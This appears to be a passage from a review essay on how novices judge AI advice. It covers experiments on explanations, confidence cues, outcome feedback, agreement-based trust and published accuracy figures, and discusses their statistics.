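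| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Explanation of why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against improve their judgment. The figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 percentage points but of right answers by 13.6. People who saw a trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments for and against.

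The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%), followed by those who saw the one-sided explanation (43.9%), the trace (41.9%), and arguments for and against (40.9%).

These comparisons are imprecise because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 14 points between two groups. Acceptance of wrong answers rose 3.8 points with one-sided explanations and fell 7.3 points with arguments for and against, and both changes are smaller than that. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether explanations make people accept more wrong answers, but it does show that people with limited knowledge accepted about half of the wrong answers in every group.

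Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time. Judging from the published rates, only about 55% of those answers were right, compared with about 44% of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful. Participants thus treated the feeling of understanding as a stronger sign of a right answer than it was.

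*Quality Without Usefulness* by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) reports 2,730 judgments about a system that forecasts a household's electricity use, all made by two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. Explanations did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks. The result may matter to developers who use models to check other models, but it is not evidence about human novices, so it does not add to the evidence that explanations raise people's confidence without improving their judgment.

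### Confidence that observers supply themselves

People may also see confidence in an AI system that has expressed none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how people judge others' confidence. In the first, 113 people chose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched what they believed were another person and a robot doing the same task, and rated how confident each seemed in every choice. In fact, the same formulas produced both agents' choices and response times.

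Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 on average and the person's at 46. Although the two performed identically, participants also judged the robot more competent (d = 0.70, conventionally a medium to large effect) and somewhat more trustworthy (d = 0.33).

Participants used speed as one cue, attributing more confidence to faster choices. Speed affected their ratings of the robot slightly more than their ratings of the person. It is a sensible cue for people, who usually answer faster when they are sure, but a computer's speed may depend mainly on its hardware.

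Prior beliefs also matter. In the seventh experiment, people watched one algorithm choose correctly 79% of the time and another 54% of the time. Both algorithms then chose correctly 65% of the time, but participants still judged the one that had started better to be more confident. When the task was naming the emotion on a face, participants judged an algorithm to be about as confident as a person, perhaps because they did not expect algorithms to be better at it.

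If a user assumes a system is confident because of what she already believes about it, and then treats that confidence as another reason to trust it, she counts the same belief twice, as she can with a reputation. Colombatto and Fleming found that people changed their own choices more often after advice from an "algorithm" than after equally accurate advice from a "person", but they did not test whether people count a belief twice in this way.

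The observers in all seven experiments were people. The artificial agents were simple simulations that gave no reasons, so the results show what people assume about an AI system's answer before any explanation influences them. They don't show whether novices are more likely than experts to make these assumptions, because Colombatto and Fleming did not compare the two.

### Users who probe and users who accept

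Experience with chatbots may make people less willing to accept a plausible answer. For *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot that explains a prediction of someone's risk of heart disease and suggests changes that would lower it. Thirty-four people used it while playing the role of a patient. The researchers call the 14 with little or no experience of conversational AI "novices" and the 20 who had used it before "informed". These labels refer only to experience with chatbots, and all participants knew something about heart disease from a patient's point of view.

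The informed users asked more follow-up questions, while the other users mostly thanked the chatbot or agreed with it. One informed user asked about the function of a ballpoint pen to see whether the chatbot would answer questions outside its subject. One of the other users trusted the chatbot because "I did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it". This is weak evidence, because that user might not notice a mistake.

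The system also displayed charts that users could compare with the chatbot's recommendations. About 65% of the informed users used them this way, compared with 29% of the others. With groups this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The informed users scored about 19% higher on questions that required using the system, a statistically significant difference. The two groups reported almost the same trust.

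Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that the inexperienced users relied on the chatbot too much, but they did not measure this. They found no invented or harmful responses in the conversations, so accepting the chatbot's advice may have done these users no harm. The informed users' advantage may have been knowing that a fluent answer can be wrong. Their questions do not show that they could have caught a medical error, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss pens may still recommend the wrong treatment.

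### When written reasons made no clear difference

*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* by Zhang (2023) seems to contradict the finding that explanations increase confidence. In this experiment, 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects. They gave a probability for each option, received advice from a version of GPT-3.5 and could then change their probabilities. Only some students saw a written justification with the recommended answer.

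Zhang measured the weight of advice, which is how far a student moved towards the recommended answer:

weight of advice = (probability after advice − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before).

For example, a student who raises the probability of the recommended answer from 20% to 60% has moved 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.37. Neither the written justification nor the label on the adviser ("AI chatbot" or "expert") had a significant effect.

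Justifications may still have an effect. Among students who believed a chatbot was advising them, a justification raised the estimated weight they gave the advice by 0.057, with a 95% range of roughly −0.06 to 0.17. The true effect could be zero, or nearly half the average weight. Zhang calculates that confirming an effect of the observed size would take a sample about four times as large.

The designs also differ in ways that could produce different results:

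| | Steyvers and colleagues | Palod and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 301 people in the US | 125 high school graduates | 118 Berkeley students |
| Comparison of explanations | Same people read all nine styles | Different people read each kind | Different people with and without |
| Own answer before the AI's | No | Only if they claimed to know it | Always |
| Measure | Estimated chance that the AI is right | Acceptance or rejection | Weight of advice |

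Differences in model or questions probably do not explain the whole conflict. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in part of their study, and they and Zhang took different selections of questions from the same large collection of academic tests.

Whether each person sees one format or both matters more, because some people trust advice far more than others do. When the same person reads both long and short explanations, their general level of trust affects both ratings and largely cancels out in the comparison. Zhang gave each student only one format, so differences between students made any effect of justifications harder to detect.

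The measures also capture different things. Zhang's students answered first, and a student may find an explanation convincing but still hesitate to change her answer. They also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could judge the adviser by its accuracy as well as its writing.

Studies also disagree on whether reasons help people tell good advice from bad. In an unplanned analysis, Zhang found that students gave correct advice more weight than incorrect advice, but only when they saw justifications. The d′ values from Palod and colleagues' experiment also suggest that reasons help, but Steyvers and colleagues found no benefit from longer explanations.

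Differences in readers' knowledge might explain this. Zhang chose topics on which college students had a reasonable chance of success, and Palod and colleagues chose people who knew enough science to follow the explanations. Most of Steyvers and colleagues' readers had no special knowledge of the questions, so they may have had little to check the reasons against. To test this, researchers would need to give the same explanations to people who know the subject and people who don't.

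The studies also differ on whether people trust language models too much. Readers overestimated the models in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, whereas Zhang's students gave the model's answers an average weight of 0.37 and would have scored best with about 0.61. Whether a persuasive explanation harms users therefore depends partly on how accurate the agent is and how much they already trusted it. Text that made every answer more convincing could have improved the scores of Zhang's students, even if it didn't help them tell which answers were wrong.

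## Does experience with an agent correct a wrong first judgement?

Experience can correct a wrong first judgement only if the user at least sometimes finds out whether the agent was right, which researchers call outcome feedback. People who imagined owning a feeding robot received this feedback, and the effect of the robot's customer reviews faded. The novices in the insect experiment received no outcome feedback and still overestimated the classifier at the end.

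### How often the truth comes out

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) gives the weather as an example of a question whose answer people can often check before they next consult a voice assistant. Anyone who hears a forecast of rain can look out of the window the next day.

Suppose a forecasting service is right either 90% or 70% of the time, and a user thinks both equally likely. If she checks 20 forecasts and finds 18 right, the odds that she has the better service rise to about 10 to 1. With daily forecasts, this takes 20 days. A patient who receives two serious diagnoses every ten years would need a century to collect 20 outcomes, and she may never learn whether some of the diagnoses were right.

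A decision can also prevent people from seeing the evidence that would test it. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never sees how that applicant would have done. Similarly, a client who settles a lawsuit on an AI system's advice won't find out what a court would have awarded.

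When people see the results of advice only if they follow it, unjustified distrust can last longer than unjustified trust. People who follow a poor agent will see it fail, but those who ignore a good agent won't see the successes that would show they had misjudged it.

### Using one's own answers to mark the agent's

A user who never learns whether an agent's advice was right can still compare it with her own answer. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) propose that people trust an adviser more when the advice matches the answer they had already reached, and less when it doesn't. The surer they were of their answer, the more their trust changes. Someone who is 80% sure of one of two answers, and whose confidence is accurate, can infer that an adviser who disagrees has only a 20% chance of being right.

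A little arithmetic shows when this works. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability a, the agent is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

chance of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The table applies this formula to a good agent and a mediocre one:

| How often the user is right | Agreement with an agent that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an agent that is right 60% of the time |
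|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% |

A user who is right 70% of the time can compare two agents by counting how often each agrees with her. She agrees more often with the better agent, so she ranks them correctly, but she underestimates both because she counts her own mistakes against them. Even a perfect agent would agree with her only 70% of the time, so this method could never show her that an agent is better than she is.

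A user's confidence in her own answers can help her tell two agents apart. If she is right on 95% of the answers she feels sure about, a perfect agent would agree with her on 95% of them, and she can distinguish the agents much more clearly by using those answers. Pescetelli and Yeung note that a user who gives these answers more weight can learn that an adviser is more accurate than she is.

The rule fails for a user whose confident beliefs are mostly wrong. If only 30% of them are correct, she agrees more often with the mediocre agent than with the good one, and so prefers it. A person can be right about most things and still have this problem on one subject. Someone who firmly believes that antibiotics cure flu will disagree with a good medical agent every time the question comes up, and because she is certain, she will count each disagreement heavily against it.

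With more than two possible answers, a user can be wrong most of the time and still rank agents correctly. If there are ten possible diagnoses and mistakes scatter evenly among the wrong ones, a user who is right 30% of the time will agree with the better agent on 28% of cases and with the other on 21%. But mistakes often don't scatter evenly, because people who read the same websites tend to make the same mistakes, and an agent that learned from those websites may make them too.

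### Advisers who share the user's mistakes

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the rule in three experiments. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. The program adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71% of the time. Participants stated their confidence, heard a recorded adviser give an opinion and then answered again. About half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others learned only their own overall score after each block of trials.

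In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants'. Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Participants trusted the more accurate advisers more and moved further towards their advice. They also favoured advisers who sounded sure only when they were right. The researchers found no significant difference between people with and without feedback, although groups of 23 are too small to rule out a moderate one.

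The second experiment, with another 46 people, varied advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, because it tended to repeat their mistakes. It agreed with about 79% of their right answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so its agreement was slight evidence that the participant was wrong. Another adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with participants only 60% of the time.

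Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered most and agreement mattered less than before, but participants still gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often.

Participants who received no feedback moved slightly further towards the answers of more accurate advisers, even though they did not rate those advisers as more trustworthy. Their own confidence may have given them a clue to the advisers' accuracy, because people tend to feel surer when they are right, and accurate advisers agreed with them more often in those cases.

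The third experiment tested the role of confidence directly, using data from 48 people. All three advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with participants about 58% of the time. One agreed mostly when participants were right and felt sure, another mostly when they were right but felt unsure, and the third agreed equally often at every level of confidence.

Participants without feedback gave the highest ratings to the adviser who supported their confident answers, although the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the third adviser. Participants with feedback trusted that adviser least and preferred the one who supported their unsure answers. This preference makes sense because support is more useful to someone in doubt.

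The rule is well suited to judging dots because participants were right more often than chance, and people's confidence in such tasks usually tracks their accuracy. A patient judging a diagnosis may have neither advantage.

### The same rule with a machine

Lu and Yin tested whether people follow the rule when they work with a machine learning model. Participants read about someone at a speed-dating event and predicted whether that person wanted to see their date again. In the first experiment, 301 people judged 20 cases that, according to a pilot study, most people feel confident about. After each answer, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. They were not told the correct answers.

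The researchers created three versions of the model, which matched the usual human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the 20 cases. All three were right on 14 of them. Participants then judged ten harder cases on which all three versions gave the same predictions. Those who had used the 100% version switched to the model's answer more often than those who had used the 40% version, by about half a standard deviation. They also considered the model more accurate, competent and reliable.

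The least agreeable version was arguably more useful. Most people were confidently wrong on six of the 20 cases, and that version was right on all six. The most agreeable version made the same six mistakes as most people, so it could not help correct them.

In the second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. They relied more on the model with the higher accuracy, and agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. This suggests that a single accuracy figure can replace agreement as the basis for relying on a model. But this experiment was less able to detect an effect of agreement, because it compared agreement levels of 50% and 80% instead of 40% and 100%, and a 30-point difference had not produced a significant effect in the first experiment either. People who learned that their model was 80% accurate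 still rated it as more competent if it had agreed with them more.

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* by Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) found much less evidence for the rule. In this experiment, 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. In a training phase, an algorithm matched each participant's prediction on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. More agreement did not consistently make people rely more on the algorithm afterwards. Without feedback, five matches led to somewhat more reliance than one, but nine did not increase it further.

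The two studies may not conflict. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases that people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases that people found difficult. Participants got only 45% of the difficult cases right, and when accuracy is that close to 50%, agreement with the algorithm gives almost no information about whether it is right. Fogliato and colleagues had also told participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave them another basis for judging it.

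Agreement also made participants in the rearrest experiment more confident in their own predictions, but only if they received no feedback. A user who makes the same mistake as an agent could therefore become more confident in it, even if her trust in the agent doesn't change.

Outcome feedback lowered reliance on the algorithm in this experiment. Among participants whose algorithm had seldom agreed with them, final predictions matched the algorithm's 76% of the time without feedback and 66% of the time with it. The researchers' two models disagreed on ten of the 15 training cases, so one of them was wrong each time. Participants who saw the outcomes would therefore have seen many errors, which may explain the drop.

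### When a user can judge only part of the work

Many users know enough to check some of an agent's answers. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) describes an experiment in which 300 people judged whether a simulated AI had named pictures correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a triangle or a horse, and the others showed obscure animals, such as a markhor, or shapes the researchers had invented. Participants received no feedback. They judged the AI correctly on 99.7% of familiar shapes and 90% of familiar animals, but on only about half of the unfamiliar pictures.

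Participants used the AI's answers on familiar pictures to decide whether to accept its names for unfamiliar ones. The odds that they accepted a name were about 1.6 times as high if the AI had named the preceding familiar picture correctly rather than incorrectly. Someone who accepts half of the names after an error would therefore accept about 62% after a correct answer. The AI made most of its errors in the middle third of the experiment, so the 1.6 figure probably reflects the effect of a run of errors as well as that of the latest picture.

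This strategy is sensible if the agent is about equally good at both kinds of task, but Pareek and colleagues point out that it misleads people if the agent isn't. For example, a patient might test a medical agent by asking about the sprained ankle she had last year. A good answer is some evidence that the agent knows medicine, but ankle sprains are common and much easier to diagnose than autoimmune diseases. The questions she can check are likely to be the easy ones, so this test will often make an agent look better than it is on the questions she needs it for.

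The experiment also tested whether a message could restore trust. The AI was right about 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% again in the third. Before the third phase, some participants saw an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or an announcement that the AI's model had been updated. Although everyone then saw the same improvement, trust recovered only partly among people who saw no message, while it rose above its original level among those who saw the update announcement. The announcement gave people a reason to expect better answers on unfamiliar pictures, where they could not check for themselves.

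### What carries over to a new task

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people's experience with an AI on one type of task affects their expectations of it on the next. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated AI on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. Each time, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

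People carried part of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For each extra 10 points someone gave the AI at the end of a task, they gave it about 3 more at the start of the next, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Experience must account for some of this carryover, because the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left participants' own ratings out of the analysis. Some could also come from people who are optimistic about AI whatever they see.

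Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of impressions from one task to another as irrational, because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. A user who knows nothing else about a system can reasonably take good work on one task as weak evidence that its makers are competent. How much she should carry over depends on how strongly ability on one task correlates with ability on the other. In this experiment the AI was poor at grammar and excellent at pictures, so carrying over either impression misled people.

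Within a task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. At the start, each person said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong, and the researchers calculated the required change from those answers.

Suppose a user estimates that an AI is right 70% of the time, and holds that estimate as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its answers. She then sees ten more, and three are right. Under Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be (7 + 3) ÷ 20, or 50%. If she changes her estimate by only half that much, she ends at 60%, twice the AI's actual accuracy of 30% on the task. Ten answers are too few to correct a belief held this firmly, even for someone who follows Bayes' rule, and a user who learns more slowly ends up further from the truth.

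The estimate of one half is uncertain because it depends on how well people can predict their own reactions. If their predictions were noisy, the analysis could understate how quickly people learned. But the estimate stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 when the researchers changed their rules for excluding implausible answers.

Participants handed more questions to the AI when they expected it to be right and fewer when they felt confident in themselves. A wrong expectation from an earlier task could therefore lead them to make the wrong decision about who should do the next one.

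### When the agent gets better or worse

AI systems also change, so a judgement that was once right can become wrong. In *How do people incorporate advice from artificial agents when making physical judgments?*, Brockbank, Wang and colleagues (2022) had 244 people play 96 rounds of a video game. A ball flew from one point on a circle to another, and the player had to place a paddle where it would land. An artificial partner suggested a position, which the player could accept or change. Players then saw whether the paddle caught the ball.

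One group of players had a reliable partner, and following its suggestions would catch the ball about 80% of the time. A second group had an unreliable partner, with a rate of about 20%. A third group's partner improved steadily from about 20% to about 80%, and a fourth group's declined from about 80% to about 20%.

Players with better partners might change fewer suggestions because fewer needed changing. To rule this out, the researchers included eight rounds in which every partner's suggestion missed by the same small amount, about 16 degrees. Players with the reliable partner corrected these suggestions less often, and by less, than players with the unreliable one. They had learned from experience to trust their partner, which made them less accurate in these rounds.

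Averaged over the whole game, the improving and declining partners were equally good. Yet players treated the improving partner much like the unreliable one and the declining partner much like the reliable one. Brockbank and colleagues suggest that early rounds may count for more, but say that this needs confirmation. Another possible explanation is that people whose partner started badly had to place the paddle themselves from the beginning, so they may have become better at it and needed less help.

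The researchers asked players how often they would expect to intervene in another 96 rounds. Players with the declining partner gave a higher figure than for the rounds they had played, but players with the improving partner did not give a lower one. The experienced participants in the insect experiment were similarly slow to credit improvement. An agent that starts badly may therefore need a long run of good results before its users trust it, even when they can see those results.

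### More trust, but only slightly better predictions

Outcome feedback can also raise trust without improving decisions much. In two experiments by Ahn and colleagues, 800 and 711 people predicted the chance that a speed-dating couple would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples alone, then judged the same couples again with predictions from an AI model that was about 79% accurate on new cases. Some participants learned the actual outcome after each couple. Some also saw a chart of the factors that influenced the model's predictions, either in general or for that couple.

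The table shows the effect of each kind of information in standard deviations, using the middle of each published 95% range. A negative effect on error is an improvement:

| Information added | Weight of advice (800 people) | Weight of advice (711 people) | Error (800 people) | Error (711 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Chart of factors in general | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
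| Chart of factors for this couple | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Feedback reliably made people follow the AI more, but it significantly reduced error only in the larger experiment. The charts had smaller effects on how much people followed the AI, and these effects were not consistent across different measures. The charts had no significant effect on error.

Ahn and colleagues attribute the modest gain to more extreme reactions. The share of predictions that went beyond the AI's rose from 8% without feedback to 21% with it. For example, someone who first predicted 40% and then saw the AI's prediction of 60% might answer 80%. The share that moved away from the AI's prediction rose from 3% to 7%.

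Moving away from the AI did make predictions worse on average. Going beyond it was less clearly a mistake, because the researchers' equation puts the greatest improvement at a weight of advice of about 2, which is the move from 40% to 80% in the example. This may be partly because they measured error as the distance between the prediction and what happened, which favours extreme predictions. If a second date has a 70% chance, someone who says 100% will be off by 0.30 on average, while someone who says 70% will be off by 0.42. Under the squared error that determined participants' pay, 70% is the better answer.

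Feedback of this kind can also improve calibration without improving resolution, because seeing the AI get one couple wrong does little to help people predict whether it will be wrong about the next.

Some participants reacted as though one error by the AI predicted another. When they had followed the AI and its prediction was worse than their own first guess, they gave its advice less weight in judging the next couple, and their predictions became less accurate. Even a sensible user will have this experience fairly often with a model that is wrong about one time in five.

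## What helps novices judge an expert agent better?

A remedy can make an agent's decisions easier for a novice to understand or give her better secondary cues. It can also leave her with less to judge by having someone else catch the agent's mistakes before they reach her.

Any of these can change how much a user trusts the agent without helping her tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an agent is right 65% of the time, and its user accepts half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. After a redesign, she accepts 70% of each, so she is no better at telling them apart. Out of every 100 answers, she now accepts 13 more right ones and 7 more wrong ones. She gains from this if she would have done worse alone, but loses if one wrong answer does far more harm than a right one does good.

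### Letting the user take part in the recommendation

Someone who can't identify a bird can still see that it has a yellow throat. If an AI system asks for such details before it names the species, the user contributes something she understands and may notice when the answer doesn't match what she saw.

Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, compared three ways of getting an AI's help to identify birds. The 28 participants came from a university community and named an average of 0.8 birds out of five in a test beforehand. Each then looked at 24 photographs and said whether they agreed with the AI's suggestion. For eight photographs, they only asked for the suggestion. For another eight, they first described at least three features of the bird, and for the remaining eight the AI also proposed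 which features to describe. The AI was right on five of the eight birds in each version.

Participants agreed with 34% of the suggestions they simply asked for, 50% of those that followed their own description, and 48% of those that followed a guided description. They said "no" only 5 times in 672, so when they didn't agree, they nearly always answered "not sure".

Involving people by having them describe the bird did not help them tell when to trust the AI, although Gomez and colleagues had expected it to. After describing the bird without guidance, participants accepted 51% of the right suggestions and 49% of the wrong ones. With guidance, they accepted 47% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. In both cases d′, a measure of how well they told right suggestions from wrong ones, is practically zero.

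The extra agreement was still reasonable. The AI was right on 63% of the birds and the participants could name hardly any, so they would have done best to accept all of its answers.

The AI did not use the descriptions, because the researchers had fixed every suggestion in advance. Participants still trusted it more after giving it descriptions, and they decided faster, in about 5.5 seconds instead of 7.5. This should worry designers, because a developer could add a similar form to any system and gain trust without making the system more accurate. A system that really used the descriptions might deserve the extra trust.

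Participants in the experiment also had almost no way to check the suggestions. The researchers avoided birds with names like "red-winged blackbird", because a novice could have compared the name with the picture, and they chose wrong suggestions that looked similar to the right species. Involvement might help people catch errors when the details they supply can contradict the answer.

Another design makes users wait, or commit to their own answer, before they see the agent's. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work in which these "cognitive forcing functions" reduced over-reliance, but note that the method assumes users know something about the task. A patient, for example, gains little from comparing her own diagnosis with the system's.

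### Telling people where a system is weak

A user who knows that a skin-cancer app can misread blurred photographs can distrust its answers to them. A good warning could therefore improve her resolution as well as lower her trust.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a warning of this kind on 418 people in the UK. Each participant rated an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Beside each image, they saw a score for how likely it was to show melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the pixels that had influenced the AI's prediction.

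Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions. A second group saw examples in which the AI was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one example of each kind. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's prediction a lot.

People who received this warning trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples (0.73 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also thought the AI was more accurate. Both differences remained when the researchers adjusted for things like people's general trust in AI. A questionnaire about the system as a whole also showed a difference, but it disappeared after the same adjustment.

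The warned group had also seen two examples that the other group had not, so comparing them can't show whether a system seems more honest when its makers admit a weakness. A fairer comparison is with people who saw one confident and one unconfident example but no warning. Their trust averaged 0.71, and the 0.02 gap between them and the warned group could easily be chance. The warning itself may have had no effect, and there is no sign that it made anyone more cautious.

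There may have been little overtrust to correct. In all five groups, average trust in the predictions was close to the share that were right, although Ventura and colleagues caution that this could be a coincidence. Their calibration measure compares averages over 15 cases, so it can't show whether people trusted right predictions more than wrong ones. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right.

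The set of cases people saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust in the predictions, and the introductory information they had read beforehand explained 5.4%. Ventura and colleagues think the cases mattered far more than the information. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust was calibrated, and the information about 3%. These figures exaggerate the difference because the researchers measured calibration as the distance between trust and accuracy, and accuracy differed between sets. The set would have explained some of the variation in that distance even if every participant had given identical ratings.

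All the participants also learned the ABCDE rule, a checklist for examining moles by their asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time. Teaching novices part of the domain is the most direct way to help them understand an expert's decisions. But everyone had the same lesson, so the study can't show whether it helped.

A warning also fails if the user can't recognise the situation it describes. Users can follow a warning that an app is unreliable on blurred photographs, because they can see the blur, but a warning that it is unreliable on one rare type of melanoma doesn't help someone who can't identify that type.

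### Publishing an accuracy figure

An accuracy figure replaces a user's guess about an agent with a measurement, so it should matter most when the guess was badly wrong.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this on lie detection with 545 people in the United States. Participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each participant guessed who the real person was in five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guess for each one and could adopt it or keep their own.

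The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, but the researchers picked the transcripts so that it was right on one, two or three of the five. They told about half of the participants how many it had got right. The table shows how often people switched to a different answer because of the AI, and how their accuracy changed from their first guesses:

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
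|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

People who weren't told the AI's accuracy expected it to be right on about three transcripts out of five, whichever version they had. This was correct for the best version, so disclosing its accuracy changed little. The other two versions were less accurate than people expected, and people switched less when they were told the accuracy.

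The clearest harm from hiding the figure was the 5-point loss with the worst version. However, the two groups who used that version finished with nearly the same accuracy, 26% without the figure and 25% with it, because the group that saw the figure had made worse first guesses. There is therefore stronger evidence that showing the figure reduced reliance on poor advice than that it improved results.

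Disclosing the agent's accuracy did not get people to make full use of its best version. The informed group knew that this version was right 60% of the time and could have matched that by adopting all of its guesses, but they scored only 46%. People given these transcripts got about 37% right on their own, yet their average confidence in their guesses was about 60%. Someone this overconfident has little reason to follow an agent that is right 60% of the time, so she may need to be told her own accuracy as well as the agent's.

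Like any cue about an agent as a whole, the figure also couldn't show participants which of the five guesses to adopt.

The figures in this experiment were better than a real user could expect because they described the same transcripts that participants were judging, whereas a published figure comes from other cases. Ventura and colleagues cite a review in which the accuracy of skin-cancer classifiers varied substantially between datasets and settings, so a figure based on one hospital's images may be wrong for photographs taken on a phone.

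### Choosing among good and bad systems

Accuracy figures can help a user more when there are several systems to choose from. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a small version of Akerlof's market for lemons, with AI systems in place of used cars. Each of 330 people made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems.

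The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. New systems replaced the old ones after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw accuracy labels, which were high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. These misleading labels stand for systems that do well on a benchmark and badly in use. The table shows how accurate a system would be if a user picked one at random or picked one with a high label, and how many more correct answers people gave per ten decisions when they had labels:

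| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a random system | Accuracy of a system with a high label | Extra correct answers per ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The labels did not change how often people used an AI system, but people who saw them chose bad systems less often. The labels helped people tell good systems from bad ones, but not a single system's right answers from its wrong ones.

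The same kind of label was much less useful in the worst market. When nine systems are bad, one good system and three bad ones have high labels, so a user who trusts a high label picks a bad system three times out of four. Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own, so they should have ignored this market entirely. But people without full information handed over about a third of their decisions. Although they saw whether each answer was right, their estimates of how many systems were bad did not improve significantly.

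Another 30 people faced the worst market with a second label, for data quality, which revealed the one good system. They gave about three more correct answers per ten decisions than people with no labels. But they used an AI system for only 57.7% of decisions, so they missed nearly five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust as reasons, but did not test them. Some participants may also have reasonably doubted that the labels were true.

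### What developers leave out

The researchers in that experiment labeled every system, but in a real market, developers mostly decide what to publish about their own products.

Economists have an argument for why this freedom might do no harm. Suppose four systems are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and their developers can prove it at no cost. If nobody publishes a figure, users assume the average, 75%, for each. The developers of the two best systems therefore gain by publishing. Users then assume 65% for the other two, so the developer of the 70% system publishes too. Only the developer of the worst system publishes nothing, and users can infer that system's accuracy.

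This "unraveling" breaks down if users don't treat silence as a bad sign. According to Erlei and colleagues, it is often incomplete because sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, or make the information complicated. They note that AI developers can highlight favourable benchmarks and say less about limitations. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe their systems, vary widely in how informative they are.

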